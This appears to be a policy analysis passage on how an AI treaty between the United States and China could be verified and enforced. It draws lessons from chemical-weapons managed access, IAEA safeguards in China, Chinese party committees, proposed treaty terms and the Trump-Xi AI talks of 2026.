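Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets but still let inspectors answer their question. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out how it works in a challenge inspection, which a country can request if it suspects another of a violation. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, notes that these inspections can take place at any site, declared or undeclared.

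The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also let inspectors choose a sample of rooms instead of showing them every room. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance another way.

Most of these measures would work at an AI developer. An inspector could test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen without reading its code, by running the test on a sealed computer that shows only the score. If she wants to know what the company has been training, the company could hide the names of 500 projects and let her choose 20 to examine. But logging off the computers would defeat the purpose of an inspection meant to find out what they were doing.

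The Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable would be far too slow for inspecting AI companies. The host can keep inspectors out of a site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Removing every trace of a nerve agent from a factory in that time is difficult, but a company can delete its training logs in minutes. Developers would therefore have to commit to their records in advance, for example by regularly giving inspectors hashes of them.

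No country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A request amounts to a public accusation, and a government may not want to make one against an important trading partner. Random visits avoid this problem because they imply no suspicion, so an AI agreement should make them routine.

Enforcement would also have to differ from the OPCW's. According to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, the OPCW has handled lapses with measures ranging from informal clarification to technical assistance. Countries can take grave cases to the UN Security Council, but China and the United States can each veto action there. An AI agreement between them would therefore need penalties that either side can impose without the other's consent, such as suspending chip sales or some of its own obligations.

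### Why China's nuclear safeguards are a poor model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not secretly divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. China is one of five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, and it accepts inspections voluntarily. The IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989) gives China a great deal of control over them:

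- China decides which civilian facilities to list and can add or remove them as it sees fit. The IAEA can choose only from that list.
- China can reject individual inspectors. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the matter goes to the IAEA's board.
- China can withdraw nuclear material from inspection by giving notice.

In 2019 the facilities under inspection in China were one power reactor, one research reactor and one enrichment plant, according to Hiroshima for Peace. By July 2025 China had 59 power reactors (IAEA, 2025). It also has a supplementary agreement called an Additional Protocol, in force since 2002 according to the IAEA. In many countries such a protocol lets inspectors visit additional places at short notice, but China's does not.

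The other four nuclear-weapon states, including the United States, also have voluntary agreements. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reported the IAEA's conclusion that, for 2024, material in "selected facilities" in the five countries had remained in peaceful use or had been withdrawn from inspection as the rules allowed. That conclusion is reasonable, since the agreements were not meant to stop these countries from making weapons.

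An AI agreement would aim to restrain the countries with the leading developers, so it could not let those countries choose what to show. If a government listed only three of its 50 large data centres, inspectors could watch those three perfectly and learn nothing about the other 47. A voluntary list might still be useful as a trial in which inspectors could practise and both sides could test equipment.

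If China considers design information particularly sensitive, its nuclear agreement lets IAEA staff examine it on Chinese territory without taking a copy, and requires China to keep the information available for them to check again. This provision is well worth copying in an AI agreement, where inspectors could examine model weights and training code in the same way.

### Independent regulators or competent ones

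*A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would give national regulators the power to license advanced AI, stop training runs and dissolve companies. It asks for these regulators to be independent of political decision-making, because a regulator that takes orders from the government cannot enforce a treaty against it.

No Chinese regulator is independent of the party leadership. In 2020 the authorities halted a huge share sale by the financial company Ant Group at the last minute, after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation. Chinese regulators can evidently act very forcefully, but the leadership decides when they do. If a treaty required political independence, China would probably refuse to sign or would create a regulator that was independent in name only. On this view, negotiators should ask for technical competence, transparency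 and support from the central leadership, all of which China can provide.

Nuclear safety is the best example supporting this approach. In July 2025 a 24-member IAEA team finished a 12-day review of China's nuclear regulator. The team interviewed the regulator's staff and watched them oversee sites including a power plant and a research reactor. Its leader, a former chief nuclear inspector of Britain, said China had made impressive progress in establishing a "capable and independent regulatory body". The IAEA also recommended improvements, including a documented process for planning inspections.

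The review does not show that China's nuclear regulator could defy the Communist Party. In nuclear safety, independence mainly means separation from the bodies that promote nuclear power. China's regulator belongs to the environment ministry, and a different agency oversees the industry. China's leaders also have strong reasons to want safe reactors, so the regulator rarely has to choose between safety and loyalty. But an AI agreement might forbid things the leadership wants, such as secretly training a model for cyberattacks.

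A competent Chinese regulator with central backing could probably deal with careless managers and with local officials who protect a favourite company, but it could not stop a breach that the leadership had ordered. Negotiators should therefore accept that the regulator will not be independent and insist on an independent foreign verifier.

### Party committees as treaty enforcers

China's central authorities could support a treaty inside companies through the companies' party committees. If China wrote the treaty's rules into its law, the committees' existing duty to oversee legal compliance would cover those rules.

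The party leadership would first instruct lower party bodies to enforce the treaty, and those bodies would pass the instruction to each developer's committee. The committee's secretary would ask for safety test results before every release and report any refusal to the party body above. A manager who ignored the secretary could damage his party career as well as his company. This would work even at a developer where the state owned no shares, and American regulators have no equivalent.

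The main objection is that the same channel could carry an order to break the treaty. The committee would have to obey and keep the order secret.

Suppose developers would commit 100 breaches without the committees, 80 on their managers' initiative and 20 on government orders. If the committees prevented three-quarters of the managers' breaches and none of the government-ordered ones, 40 would remain. That would be a great improvement, but the share ordered by the government would rise from a fifth to half. The foreign verifier would therefore need to focus more on breaches that no Chinese body would report.

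Party committees could thus be valuable enforcers, but their reports should not count as verification. The leadership could give the verifier a copy of its written instruction to the committees, and the agreement could treat any contrary instruction from a party body as an act of the state. Inspectors should also have managed access to records of what a committee discussed before a model's release. China may refuse because party records are often secret. In that case, inspectors could interview engineers separately and ask whether the committee saw the test results and what it did about them.

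### Specimen terms

One core term of an agreement could define a "covered developer" as any company that trains models above an agreed level of ability or computing power.

1. Declaration: each government declares every share, vote, veto, board seat and right to information that any level of government holds in a covered developer or its affiliates. It also declares any ruling-party organisation inside them, and reports changes within 30 days.
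2. Responsibility: each government answers for a breach by any covered developer that has its headquarters, researchers or chips on its territory, whoever owns the company or ordered the breach. Acts of a ruling party's bodies count as acts of the state. The penalty is much lower if the government reports and stops the breach itself.
3. Choice of sites: the verifier chooses which sites, records and staff to inspect, whether or not the government has declared them. The host can use managed access, but it must offer another way to answer any question it blocks. The developer must preserve all its records as soon as it receives notice.
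4. Protection of sources: each government gives staff legal permission to speak to the verifier and allows regular private meetings with everyone in relevant jobs. Trying to identify or punish a source is itself a breach.
5. Equal application: the same terms cover American, Chinese and all other government holdings, including shares in public funds or citizens' accounts. No government can create exemptions through domestic law.

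| Term | Failure it prevents | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A government secretly uses a veto or board seat | A prospectus or leak reveals a right the government did not declare |
| Responsibility | A government blames a company it claims not to control | It responds to proof of a breach by disputing who gave the order |
| Choice of sites | A government shows inspectors only compliant sites | Visits to new sites start late, or chips and staff move just before them |
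| Protection of sources | Fear silences the people who know most | Staff give identical answers, or lose their jobs after meeting inspectors |
| Equal application | One side escapes rules it imposes on the other | One side's inspectors wait much longer for visas and licences |

Both governments would find the responsibility term difficult. The US government would have to answer for private companies in which it owns nothing, though it accepted the same principle for space companies in 1967. China would have to accept that the party's acts count as the state's. It could hardly argue that the party and the state are unrelated, because its constitution has explicitly provided for the party's leadership since 2018.

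The right to choose sites is valuable partly because it can be used immediately. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspections can often make up for monitoring technology that is not ready. If one side cannot yet accept foreign sensors in its data centres, it could offer more frequent visits until it can.

To apply equally, the agreement needs to ban domestic exemptions, because the United States has created some before. Congress's 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. If Congress did the same with an AI agreement, China could copy the exemptions and refuse to open its most important data centres.

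### The talks between Trump and Xi

American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI several times in 2026 but have not agreed to anything like these terms. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping talked about limits on AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). The Washington Examiner described the next talks as the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration in *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

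After a three-day summit in Washington in September, the United States and China announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

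A breach of the military pledge would be easy to attribute to the state, because armed forces are state organs, but compliance would be extremely hard to verify. An officer who spent two seconds approving each target a computer had chosen would arguably be "involved", and a foreign inspector would have little chance of finding out how long he had taken.

The incident channel is more relevant to developers, but it depends on each government's willingness to report. A government with shares in a developer might wait to see whether an incident became public before reporting it. The channel would be more useful if the two sides agreed in advance which incidents they must report and how quickly.

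Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained unresolved in Shenzhen. Access to American chips could be a strong incentive for China to accept inspections. But if the United States trades that access for something else, such as farm purchases, it will have less to offer or withhold in an AI agreement.

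The two governments could start by exchanging declarations of the rights they hold in companies, which would require no inspectors or new technology. China would have to disclose the terms of its AI fund's investment in DeepSeek, and the United States would list its stakes in Intel and IBM and any future stake in OpenAI. Each side could check part of the other's declaration against what it already knows. If China's list left out the state's right to a board seat at ByteDance's subsidiary, for example, American officials would have good reason to doubt the rest.
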